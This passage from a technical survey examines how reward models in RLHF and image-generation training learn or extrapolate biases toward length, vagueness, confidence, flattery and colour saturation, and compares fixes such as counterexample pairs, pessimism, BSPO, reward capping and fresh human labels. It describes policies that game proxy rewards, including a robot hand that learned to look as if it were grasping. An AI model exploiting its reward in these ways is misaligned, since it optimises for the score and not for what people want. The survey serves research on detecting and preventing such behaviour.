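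The results for length and vagueness are the strongest evidence for amplification. Both attributes had about the same correlation with the labels in the training sample as with people's choices on the rewritten pairs, where people mostly rejected the longer answer. Yet the reward models favoured both attributes. Counting choices exaggerates a preference but does not reverse it, so it cannot explain this result.

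Even so, a simple correlation between length and preference can hide how length relates to the labels when other qualities are held fixed. If longer answers in the collection tended to have some other fault, a model could correctly learn that length is good when that fault is absent. The base models may also have contributed, since preferences a reward model inherits from pretraining can persist after training on tens of thousands of comparisons.

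None of the studies isolates extrapolated bias.

| Study | Copied bias | Amplified bias | Extrapolated bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singhal and colleagues | Can detect it, by balancing the labels | Some evidence, from confident mistakes | No test |
| Zhao and colleagues | Only as an overall rate, not length by length | Only by counting choices | No test, since the curve covers lengths in the dataset |
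| Fein and colleagues | No comparison with labels | No comparison with labels | Possible in the wordy answers, but without a check of coverage |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Some evidence, from 2,500 training pairs | Can detect a preference opposite to people's | Cannot separate it from amplification |

Rewriting an answer once gives only two scores to compare, which is too few to show whether the score would keep rising as more jargon was added. To detect extrapolation, researchers would need several versions of each answer with steadily more of the attribute being tested, people's choices among those versions, and a count of the training comparisons at each level. A model would be extrapolating badly if its scores matched people's choices at levels with many training comparisons but differed from them at levels with few or none.

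The rewritten answers may still fall outside coverage because of how they combine length and uninformativeness. Long answers and uninformative answers are both common in preference data, but answers that are long because someone padded them may be rare. If so, the comparisons provide little evidence about how to score that combination.

### Repair by added counterexamples

If the labels do not distinguish an attribute from the qualities that accompany it, developers can add comparisons that do. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for training pairs in which neither answer had the attribute, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then paired the altered answer with the original chosen answer, which they kept as the preferred one. They fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these new pairs per attribute, and also included some ordinary comparisons when the attribute was structure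 or jargon.

The average gap between people's and the models' preference rates fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Disagreement on individual pairs fell by about 23 points for vagueness and 17 for jargon. For length it fell by 3.4 points, but the confidence interval ran from a drop of 17.8 to a rise of 11.0, so the improvement could be due to chance. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Training on length, jargon and vagueness together gave similar results, and the preference for longer answers fell from 60.1% to 45.2%.

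Disagreement rose slightly for structure and flattery. The models had not been overrating either attribute, and the method makes each one a sign of a losing answer whether or not people dislike it. The new pair also contains no direct evidence about how much the attribute itself matters, because the rejected answer was already the worse one. A person's judgement between two answers that differ only in the attribute would provide that evidence, and it could favour either answer.

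### When a penalty moves the pressure elsewhere

A correction that works on the intended attribute can still change others. Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty made a policy more confident and less accurate. The reward in their experiment came from the same Skywork model that led RewardBench 2. They trained four policies with a penalty of 4 points per 100 tokens, four with a penalty of 8 points, and four without a penalty.

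As the penalty increased, average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens and stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Accuracy on TriviaQA's open-ended questions dropped from 56% to 41%, while accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Confidence also became a poorer guide to correctness, with the chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than an incorrect one falling from 0.72 to 0.65.

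Reward models' tendency to penalize hedging is a plausible explanation. Fein and colleagues found that the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer began with a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure". Hedging therefore already lowers reward, and a length penalty lowers it further. The rise in confidence was small, though, and the experiment does not rule out that shorter answers also hurt accuracy by leaving out useful reasoning.

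A calculation based on the bell-curve setting that Lamparth and colleagues use in their proofs shows how removing a reward for length can make answers more confident. Let the reward be length plus confidence, each measured in standard deviations from the starting policy's average, and let β = 1. Suppose longer answers from the starting policy tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.5. The best policy's average for each attribute is then that attribute's weight in the reward minus half the other's weight. With both weights at 1, length and confidence each rise by 0.5. If a correction sets the weight on length to zero and leaves the weight on confidence at 1, length falls to −0.5 and confidence rises to 1, because the reward no longer favors longer answers, which tend to be less confident.

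If length and confidence were uncorrelated in the starting policy, the same correction would leave confidence unchanged. A test on a fixed set of answers gives identical results in both cases, because the corrected reward and the test answers are the same. Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this by constructing four starting policies for which any score on the fixed test set is the same, even if the tester knows the true reward. The correction works without side effects for one policy, works but raises another unwanted attribute for the second, and lowers true quality for the other two.

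The length penalty did not significantly change how often the policy gave in to users in the training runs, though it could also favour flattery. When Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others.

Lamparth and colleagues recommend using a corrected reward to train, or select answers from, at least two starting policies, and measuring length, confidence and flattery in the results as well as correctness. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported results to rule out that the bias had shifted to another attribute. Zhao and colleagues trained policies with their corrected rewards and reported length and general quality, but did not measure confidence or flattery. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested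 their repaired models only on rewritten pairs and RewardBench, so their results do not show what a policy trained with those models would write.

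## Colour saturation in image generation

Software can increase the colour saturation of a picture without changing anything else, whereas rewriting an answer to make it longer or vaguer usually changes other things too. Saturation measures how far a colour is from grey. In one common definition, it is the difference between the largest and smallest of a pixel's red, green and blue values, divided by the largest. A pixel with values of 200, 150 and 100 has a saturation of 0.5, while grey has 0 and pure red has 1. Saturation therefore has a maximum, unlike length, and a policy that always gained reward from more saturation would push its pictures towards that maximum.

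Many viewers like vivid pictures but few like garish ones, so there is plausibly a level of saturation that people like best. *Aesthetics Without Semantics* (2025) gives some evidence for this. Among unaltered images, more colourful ones had higher beauty ratings. The study also included images that people had made uglier, some by draining the colour and others by exaggerating it. When these images were added to the analysis, the correlation reversed, and the ugly images formed two clusters, one at low saturation and one at high.

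This shows that both extremes can be ugly, but not which amount of colour is best. The pattern may not hold for all photographs, since the correlation with colourfulness was absent in AVA, a large collection of rated photographs. Still, the reversal resembles the calculated example of a preference for a moderate amount. Ordinary images alone would suggest that more colour is better, and only the altered ones show that there can be too much.

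### From choices between pictures to a reward

An image reward model takes a prompt and a picture and returns a score. Two widely used ones, HPSv2 and PickScore, are versions of CLIP fine-tuned on people's choices between pictures made from the same prompt. CLIP is a network that turns a picture and a text into two lists of numbers and measures how closely they align. HPSv2's dataset, described in *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), has about 798,000 of these choices between pictures, and PickScore's dataset, Pick-a-Pic, has about 584,000.

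Both models train on the Bradley-Terry loss. For two pictures with scores r₁ and r₂, their papers write the predicted probability that the first is preferred as e^r₁ / (e^r₁ + e^r₂). *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) shows that this equals σ(r₁ − r₂).

An image generator can then play the part of the policy and train against these scores, as a language model does.

### Over-saturation under HPSv2

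In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used HPSv2 to train FLUX.1-dev, a generator that turns random noise into a picture step by step. They made eight pictures for each of 5,000 prompts, all from the same starting noise, with further randomness added during generation. The HPSv2 score kept rising, but at around training step 160 the pictures became severely over-saturated.

Other reward models also scored the trained generator higher than the original. Its average rose from 1.27 to 1.34 on ImageReward, from 22.42 to 22.62 on PickScore and from 6.13 to 6.20 on a predictor of aesthetic ratings, even though its pictures tended to be over-saturated. Its score on a test of how well pictures match their prompts fell from 61.3 to 58.8. Agreement between reward models is therefore weak evidence of quality, since they may all give higher scores to strong colour.

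Wang and colleagues blame the training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO doesn't use the raw score R of a picture. It uses the advantage,

A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation,

where the group is the set of pictures made for one prompt. Suppose four of the eight pictures score 0.330 and the other four 0.331. The standard deviation is 0.0005, so the advantages are −1 and 1. They would also be −1 and 1 if the scores were 0.2 and 0.4. The Bradley-Terry loss ties the size of a score difference to how strongly people agree, and GRPO discards that information. Wang and colleagues call the result an "illusory advantage", in which trivial score differences drive large updates.

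This explanation is an alternative to extrapolation, because it requires no large error in the reward model. But dividing by a positive number cannot change which pictures score above the group average. If the small differences were random, the updates would tend to cancel out over many prompts. For a steady drift towards strong colour, more saturated pictures must tend to score higher within their group. The normalisation can make that drift faster and larger.

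The direction of the drift also depended on the reward model. When Wang and colleagues used the same method to train the same generator on another reward model, UnifiedReward, the pictures became unnaturally dark instead.

To separate the effect of the training method from that of the reward model, the researchers kept UnifiedReward but replaced each picture's score with its win rate, the share of the other pictures in its group that it outscored. The pictures still drifted towards darkness, but much less. This supports their claim that the training method matters, but they did not repeat the test with HPSv2, so the result is not direct evidence about over-saturation.

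Switching to win rates may not have fixed the magnification of tiny gaps. Eight different scores always give win rates of 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, however close together the scores are. The same normalisation then always turns these into advantages from about −1.5 to 1.5, so small gaps still produce full-sized updates. Win rates do limit outliers, which could account for some of the improvement. Under the original method, one picture scoring far above seven equal ones would have an advantage of about 2.6.

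### Over-saturation without GRPO

Two experiments that trained no generator also found over-saturation alongside high scores, so GRPO cannot be the only cause.

The first concerns classifier-free guidance, a setting that strengthens a prompt's influence. At each step, the generator makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it, and combines them as

prediction without prompt + w × (prediction with prompt − prediction without prompt),

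where w is the guidance scale. Suppose the predictions were the red value of a pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, with 0.4 without the prompt and 0.5 with it. A scale of 3.5 would give 0.75, and a scale of 7.5 would give 1.15, which is more red than the pixel can show. *Guidance Matters* (2026) reports that simply raising this scale can increase HPSv2 and ImageReward scores even when the pictures become over-saturated and develop other visible faults.

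However, guidance changes the whole image, not only its saturation. The paper attributes the higher scores to a closer match with the prompt, which people also value. A reward model could therefore penalize the extra saturation and still give the image a higher score overall.

In the second experiment, Ma and colleagues used reward models to select pictures. For each prompt, they chose whichever of four generators had the highest average score, then used it to make batches of pictures over four rounds. Each round after the first started from the previous round's highest-scoring picture, blended with noise. Selecting with PickScore produced excessive saturation, while HPSv2 gave some impressive pictures but unstable results. These are judgements from looking at examples, but the procedure never divides scores by their spread, so an illusory advantage cannot explain the results.

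Over-saturation also appears in a different kind of generator, Janus-Pro, which builds a picture from a sequence of tokens, as a language model writes text. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained Janus-Pro with HPSv2 as the reward. The HPSv2 score and a separate aesthetic score both rose, but the pictures became over-saturated and matched their prompts less well. The measurements collapsed shortly after step 1,200.

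Adding a reward from an object detector, which checks whether the requested objects are present, did not remove the over-saturation. Training on the detector's reward alone produced simpler scenes centred on the objects. The kind of distortion depended on the reward, as it did with the dark pictures under UnifiedReward.

Hong and colleagues also found distorted objects and duplicated limbs under every reward they tried. They tested the reward models on 202 pairs of pictures in which only one picture had such faults. HPSv2 scored the better picture higher in 108 pairs, or 53%, which is close to chance. A reward model can therefore be insensitive to one fault and favour another, and a test for distorted objects would not detect a preference for saturation.

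### What wider training data changed

According to Ma and colleagues, HPSv2's data include low-quality photographs but no high-quality ones, and no pictures from generators newer than Stable Diffusion 2.0. Their own dataset, HPDv3, adds newer generators and 57,759 high-quality photographs. Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair, except in a separate set of choices made by users of the generator Midjourney. If people preferred good photographs with natural colours to more saturated pictures, those comparisons could teach a reward model that the most vivid picture is not always the best.

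The reward model HPSv3 is trained on this dataset and parts of earlier ones, and it replaces CLIP with Qwen2-VL 7B, a much larger network that processes pictures and text. The table shows how each change affects accuracy on HPDv3's test pairs.

| Base network | Earlier data (HPDv2) | Wider data |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 65.3% (HPSv2) | 63.5% |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 66.6% | 76.9% |

The wider data raised accuracy by about ten points with the larger network but did not help CLIP. The comparison is imperfect because HPSv2 had its own training settings, but it suggests that new preference data helps only if the network can represent what the data contains, as with the straight line in the calculated example.

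When Ma and colleagues selected pictures with HPSv3, they did not see the excessive saturation they saw with PickScore. The two reward models differ in both data and base network, so the experiment does not show which difference was responsible. In an evaluation of 100 pictures, people preferred those selected with HPSv3 to those selected with ImageReward 87% of the time, but this measures overall quality, not colour.

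Generators can still exploit weaknesses in HPSv3. In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a generator on HPSv3 for 500 steps and then asked for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. The generator added an unrequested person, and the picture still received a high score. Kao and colleagues observe that standard image reward models often put too much weight on bright lighting, high contrast, sharp detail and human subjects.

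### Varying the colours during training

Another approach is to change the colours of training pictures at random while keeping the labels fixed. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* with a Bradley-Terry reward model, a 27-billion-parameter network with a linear reward head. They trained it on about 5 million votes from Arena, a public site where people compare pictures from different generators. The votes covered more than 100 generators.

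During training, the brightness, contrast and saturation of every picture were varied by up to 5% in either direction, its hues were shifted slightly and faint noise was added. A picture with a saturation of 0.50 could therefore end up anywhere from about 0.475 to 0.525. The label recording which picture won stays the same, so a very small difference in saturation becomes a less reliable guide to the winner, and the reward model learns to depend on it less.

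The effect on larger differences is probably slight. In an ordinary linear fit, random noise in an input multiplies that input's slope by V / (V + N), where V is the variance of the real differences and N is the variance added by the noise. If each picture's saturation varies independently and evenly within 5%, N is about 0.0017. If the two pictures in a pair typically differ in saturation by 5%, V is 0.0025 and the slope shrinks by 40%. If they typically differ by 30%, V is 0.09 and the slope shrinks by only 2%. A reward model that had learned to favour much more saturated pictures would still favour them.

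This variation also contains no evidence that too much colour is bad, because a slightly more saturated winner is still labelled the winner. That evidence could come from pairs in which people preferred a natural picture to a heavily saturated version of it.

Ban and colleagues do not report a reward model trained without the colour variation, so the effect of that variation is unknown. They examined 205 failures of a generator trained using both their reward model and checks on whether its pictures followed the prompt. The two recurring problems were garbled text and a drift towards photographic realism when the prompt asked for another style. Over-saturation was not a recurring problem, but the checks, the larger network, the many votes or a different training method could explain that, rather than the colour variation.

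Training on the preference reward alone still failed. The reward kept rising, but the generator's images followed prompts less closely as training continued. In comparisons judged by a language model, the best version of the generator beat the original only 50.7% of the time.

### The missing measurement

None of these experiments plots a reward model's score against saturation with the rest of the picture held fixed, and no such plot appears to exist elsewhere. To test directly whether the reward is monotone in saturation, researchers could run the test suggested for jargon on versions of the same picture that range from grey to garish. They could then compare the scores with people's choices and with the number of training comparisons at each saturation level. If the score kept rising after people's preference began to fall, that would suggest the model was extrapolating if garish pictures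 were rare in the training data, or that it had learned the pattern from the labels if such pictures were common and usually won.

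## Methods that distrust the reward where comparisons are thin

None of the image experiments could show whether a failure came from the reward model's extrapolation or from preferences already in its labels. A developer can help to separate the two by lowering scores only where there are too few comparisons, then training a policy on the adjusted scores. If the policy no longer fails, extrapolation was part of the cause. Methods that change scores everywhere, such as length penalties or the penalty that pulls average scores towards zero, give weaker evidence about the cause, even if they work.

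### Measuring the rise and fall of true quality

Testing these methods requires a measure of true quality throughout training, and human judgements are too expensive to collect at every step. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced people with a "gold" reward model, a network with 6 billion parameters whose scores count as the truth. It labelled pairs of answers, always picking the one it scored higher. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

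The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one, and let the starting gold score be 0. Picking the best of n answers gave a gold score of about d(α − βd), and reinforcement learning gave about d(α − β ln d). α sets the early gain, and β sets how soon and how steeply the score turns down. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the best-of-n curve would peak at d = 2.5 with a gain of 1.25 and return to zero at d = 5. Halving β would double both the value of d at the peak and the gain there.

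Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Rafailov and colleagues found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits direct preference optimisation when win rates replace gold scores. However, a quadratic in d fits about as well.

With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. Above that, more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced its later decline. Training for four passes over the same comparisons was no better than training for one, but one pass over four times as many comparisons was substantially better. Larger proxies also had a smaller β. A KL penalty did not raise the gold score at any given distance and only made the policy stop sooner, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may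 depend on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues expect that most of the fall in gold score comes from answers outside the proxy's training data, because ordinary noise does not easily explain it. In their example, longer answers are always better in the data, so the proxy keeps rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. If the proxy score were instead the gold score plus independent noise, and both the gold score and the noise followed bell curves with the same variance, the gold score would rise on average half as much as the proxy score, but it would keep rising. Noise with a different distribution could also produce a fall, however, and they did not test their explanation.

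A shortage of data does not have to produce a fall either. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, analyse a setting in which the rewards of different answers are independent, so comparing two answers gives no information about a third. Their proxy gives each answer its expected reward in light of the comparisons, which for an uncompared answer is simply the average. A policy that raises this proxy's score also raises the true reward on average. The gain can be at most

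σ √(2 · min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the standard deviation of true rewards, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. If pM is 1,000, the logarithm is 7.6, and allowing more divergence than that cannot raise the bound. In this theory, scarce data limits the gain without reversing it. A reversal requires a proxy that scores some answers wrongly, as a network can when it extends a trend.

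In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, Aouad and colleagues found that the peak gain grew roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the gain were exactly proportional to √(ln M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise it by only 40%, though their fitted curves also include a constant. All the compared answers came from one policy, so the larger datasets covered more prompts but no new kinds of answer.

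All such experiments have an important limitation, because the gold model is itself a network trained on comparisons. Gao and colleagues gave theirs the same architecture as the proxies. If both models kept rewarding length past the point people like, the experiment would record an improvement. The curves can therefore understate how much a proxy rewards outputs people don't like, the failure that matters most here. They also don't capture any difference between what people choose and what they want.

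### Subtracting the uncertainty

Pessimism lowers an answer's score according to how little the comparisons constrain it. Zhu and colleagues first fit the weights θ of a linear reward. They then consider every set of weights that the data leave plausible, and judge each policy by the lowest reward that any of those sets would give it. For a single answer y, this amounts to the score

θ·(φ(y) − v) − c √((φ(y) − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(y) − v)).

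Here φ(y) is the answer's list of features and v is the list for a reference answer. The matrix Σ measures how much the compared answers differed in each direction, with a small constant added to make it invertible. The square root is large when y differs from the reference in a direction that few comparisons covered. The factor c shrinks as the number of comparisons grows.

In the calculation, people like six examples best, but the comparisons cover only two to five. The table shows how twelve examples score relative to the reference of five, given 100 comparisons of each original pair and a penalty of two standard errors.

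| Assumed form of the reward | Fitted advantage of twelve | Standard error | Advantage after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 4.3 | 0.85 | 2.6 |
| Quadratic, in a typical dataset | −4.4 | 5.25 | −14.9 |
| Line with a separate slope beyond five | Undetermined | Unlimited | Negative |

With the quadratic, the ordinary fit would favour twelve examples by chance in about one dataset in five. Pessimism reduces this to about one in 400. The standard error for five examples against two is only 0.37, so the penalty barely affects comparisons within the data.

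Pessimism protects against a wrong extrapolation only if the model allows for other extrapolations. The straight line has only one slope, and every comparison in the range of two to five examples helps to measure it. The formula therefore does not treat twelve as outside coverage, and pessimism still chooses twelve. If the model has a separate slope beyond five, no comparison constrains that slope, and more data of the same kind cannot reduce the penalty. The policy then stays at five examples, close to the best amount.

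Zhu and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall from the best policy is at most proportional to the uncertainty about the best policy's features relative to the reference, divided by the square root of the number of comparisons. The coverage condition is that this uncertainty stays bounded, which requires the data to cover the direction from the reference to the best policy but not every bad answer. The quadratic meets this condition for six examples, but the line with a separate slope does not. The same guarantee holds against any other policy, so even when the condition fails, the method does nearly as well as the best answer the data cover.

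Zhu and colleagues also show that, for any number of comparisons, there is a case with four possible answers where the policy based on the ordinary fit loses at least 0.1 points on average, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks with more data. Their proofs assume that the true reward is linear in known features. They note that the pessimistic method may not be directly usable with a neural network, and suggest approximations such as the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

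### Avoiding tokens absent from the preference data

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, come closest to a method that acts only on inputs the preference data doesn't cover. They add a second output to the reward model and train it to predict the next token of the answers in the preference data. A token is "supported" if its predicted probability at that point in the answer is above 0.0001, and an answer is supported only if all its tokens are.

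During reinforcement learning, a separate network called the value function estimates the reward that a partly written answer will eventually earn. Behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO) trains this network to predict −15 after any unsupported token, which is lower than the value of any other partial answer, so the policy learns to avoid such tokens. BSPO does not change the values of supported tokens for policies that use only those tokens.

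Support predicted the proxy's accuracy. Dai and colleagues collected answers that policies wrote during ordinary reinforcement learning and paired them with the starting policy's answers. In three runs, the proxy agreed with a gold model, based on Llama 3 8B, on 72 to 76% of supported pairs but only 58 to 62% of unsupported ones. Unsupported answers became more common as training continued.

The gold score kept rising under BSPO for proxies of three sizes, but eventually fell under most other methods. BSPO also kept improving at KL distances where the standard KL penalty had already failed, so staying near the preference data worked better than staying near the starting policy.

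The gold model was itself trained on 57,000 comparisons, so its scores for unsupported answers are also extrapolations. Dai and colleagues ran another experiment with GPT-4o as the judge, using a reward model trained on the original UltraFeedback labels. The table gives each policy's win rate against the starting policy. The reward model's score rose under all three methods.

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
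|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Lowest score of several reward models | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

These results are good evidence that extrapolation contributes to overoptimisation, because the method targets unsupported tokens and every method in the main experiment used the same proxy. The evidence would be stronger with a control that penalised the same number of supported tokens, since any restriction on the policy might slow its decline.

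Next-token probability is also only a rough measure of coverage. Suppose that after the fifth example in an answer, and after each one that follows, the predicted probability of starting another is 1%. Each of those tokens passes the threshold, so an answer with twelve examples counts as supported, even though the chance of seven extra examples in a row is one in 100 trillion. BSPO kept answers to a moderate length without a length penalty, while ordinary reinforcement learning pushed them towards the maximum. But the experiments do not test whether BSPO would stop a gradual increase in something people like in moderation.

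### Reweighting old comparisons

Another approach is to refit the reward model as the policy changes, using the comparisons already collected. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, multiply the loss for each pair of answers A and B by

(π(A) / π₁(A)) × (π(B) / π₁(B)),

where π is the current policy and π₁ is the policy that wrote the compared answers. Pairs that the current policy would be likely to write therefore count for more.

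Reweighting the comparisons can help when the reward function is too simple to fit all the data at once. In the calculated example, a straight line kept rising even when 10% of the comparisons were between answers with seven and eight examples. The line would flatten if those comparisons had about 15 times as much weight relative to the rest. They would get that weight if the current policy had become about four times as likely to write answers with seven or eight examples, relative to other answers. But if no comparison goes beyond five examples, reweighting can at most emphasise the comparisons between four and five, and the line still rises by 0.375 per example.

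Ackermann and colleagues illustrate the method with a two-dimensional task and a reward network of only four hidden units. The policy came close to the optimum in three rounds, while standard training stagnated. They then trained the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to write summaries. Its win rate against reference summaries, as judged by a gold model, was 73.6%, compared with 62.9% for standard reinforcement learning. When GPT-4.1 nano both supplied the labels and judged the final summaries, the win rate was 70.4%, compared with 57.0%. Gains on a chatbot task were smaller, at about three points.

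Reweighting probably accounts for little of this improvement. Large weights make the fit unstable, so the researchers raised the weights to the power of 0.001. With that exponent, a pair that is a million times as likely under the current policy counts only 1.4% more. They also changed the KL penalty to measure distance from the previous round's policy instead of the original one. In a comparison with one run per method, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three.

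The new KL penalty let the policy move further from the answers that people or the gold model had compared, and the policy improved. Distance from the data is therefore not harmful in itself, and the experiments with simulated robots also showed this.

### Capping the gain from high scores

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, leave the reward model unchanged but limit how much the policy can gain from a very high score. Their method, Preference As Reward, uses σ(r − r_ref) as the policy's reward, where r is the score of the policy's answer and r_ref is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. This value is the reward model's predicted probability that people prefer the policy's answer to the reference.

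With a five-example answer as the reference, the straight line from the calculated example gives a capped reward of 0.50 at five examples and 0.987 at twelve. Going from twelve to nineteen adds only 0.013, although the line itself rises by another 4.33 points. As with the ceiling from normalisation, the capped reward still rises with each added example, but a modest KL penalty can now outweigh the gain.

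In tests with Gemma 2 2B, with DeepSeek-V3 as judge, the method's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was at least five percentage points higher than those of competing methods. The method also continued to perform well over two passes through the training data. Fu and colleagues nevertheless say that exploitation of the reward model is unavoidable if training goes on long enough, as one would expect if the capped reward still rises in the wrong direction.

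The cap affects every high score, whether or not comparisons support it, so its success is weaker evidence about extrapolation than BSPO's. Fu and colleagues offer a different explanation, that the value function learns more reliably when rewards stay within a narrow range. The cap's shape also mattered. With a bounded curve that started almost flat and rose late, win rates were lower early in training, and the policy exploited the reward model later.

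### When several reward models agree on the same mistake

An ensemble is a set of reward models whose scores a developer combines, usually by lowering the reward where the models disagree. This helps only if the models disagree more on inputs the preference data doesn't cover, and models with the same inductive bias may not.

An ensemble needs members that extrapolate differently, and fitting each one to a new sample of the same comparisons does little to provide them. In the calculated example, four straight lines fitted to the same comparisons are identical, because the loss has a single minimum. If each line is fitted to its own sample of 300 comparisons, the slopes vary slightly, but the lowest of the four scores is still about 3.5 points higher for twelve examples than for five, on average. Adding one quadratic fitted to plenty of data would make the lowest score higher for five.

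Dai and colleagues tested ensembles of four reward models that differed only in their random seed. One version used the models' average score minus a multiple of the variance between their scores. A policy trained on this reward produced answers that approached the maximum length, as happened with a single reward model. This suggests that the four models largely agreed in rewarding length, although a heavier variance penalty might have worked better.

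The other version used the lowest of the four scores and produced shorter answers. In the GPT-4o experiment, taking the lowest score largely prevented the decline but gained much less than BSPO. Eisenstein and colleagues found that different pretraining runs can add variety, but their models still had the same architecture and training data and could make the same mistake.

### What caution costs

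A policy that stays within coverage also misses any real improvement beyond it. In the calculated case, one of the exact fits keeps rising by 0.375 points per example after five examples. If that fit matched people's true preference, a policy that stopped at five would miss the 2.6 points available from going to twelve. If the preference instead peaks at six, going to twelve would leave the policy 4.4 points worse off than stopping at five.

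The original comparisons fit both possibilities equally well, so the choice depends on the developer's prior beliefs. If these were the only two possibilities, stopping at five would give the higher average reward only if the probability of a peak were above 37.5%. For a robot's forward speed, a developer might reasonably act as if there is no peak, and the T-REX robots show the possible benefit of doing so.

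BSPO is guaranteed to find the best policy among those that use only supported tokens. If a better answer needs an unsupported token, the method steers the policy away from it. Pessimism has the same limit, because its guarantee is strong only relative to policies that the data cover.

### Asking people again

Unlike these methods, collecting new comparisons of the current policy's answers adds evidence about how people judge answers with twelve examples. It is therefore the only approach here that can reveal a peak beyond the original data. The calculated example showed that a few comparisons between answers with five examples and answers with twelve are enough to flatten the straight line. A more flexible score fitted to the same comparisons could turn downward.

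The choice of pairs still matters. If both answers come from a policy that now writes eleven or twelve examples, people prefer twelve to eleven only 20% of the time. This shows that the reward falls between eleven and twelve, but not whether eleven examples are better or worse than five. Comparing the policy's new answers with older ones provides that information. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing answers whose features differ in the direction that earlier comparisons covered least. For the quadratic fit, the difference in reward between twelve and five examples is about 14 times as uncertain as the difference between five and two, so their rule would favour comparing twelve with five, which are on opposite sides of the peak.

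Gao and colleagues calculated how much repeatedly collecting new comparisons might help. Suppose a policy covers the distance d in k equal steps, and the reward model is trained on fresh comparisons before each one. If α and β stay the same at every step and the distances add up, the final gold score is βd ln k higher than with a single round. At the distance where a single round would peak, four rounds would give 2.4 times the gain. They did not test this, and they expect the formula to fail when the steps become very small. In a preliminary robot test by Tien and colleagues, the policy still failed after 50 rounds of new comparisons, so fresh data may not be enough if the reward model keeps learning the wrong features.

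New labels also take time and money, which is why Ackermann and colleagues tried to do without them. And people can misjudge what they see. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. More comparisons from the same viewpoint would still have rewarded the appearance of a grasp.
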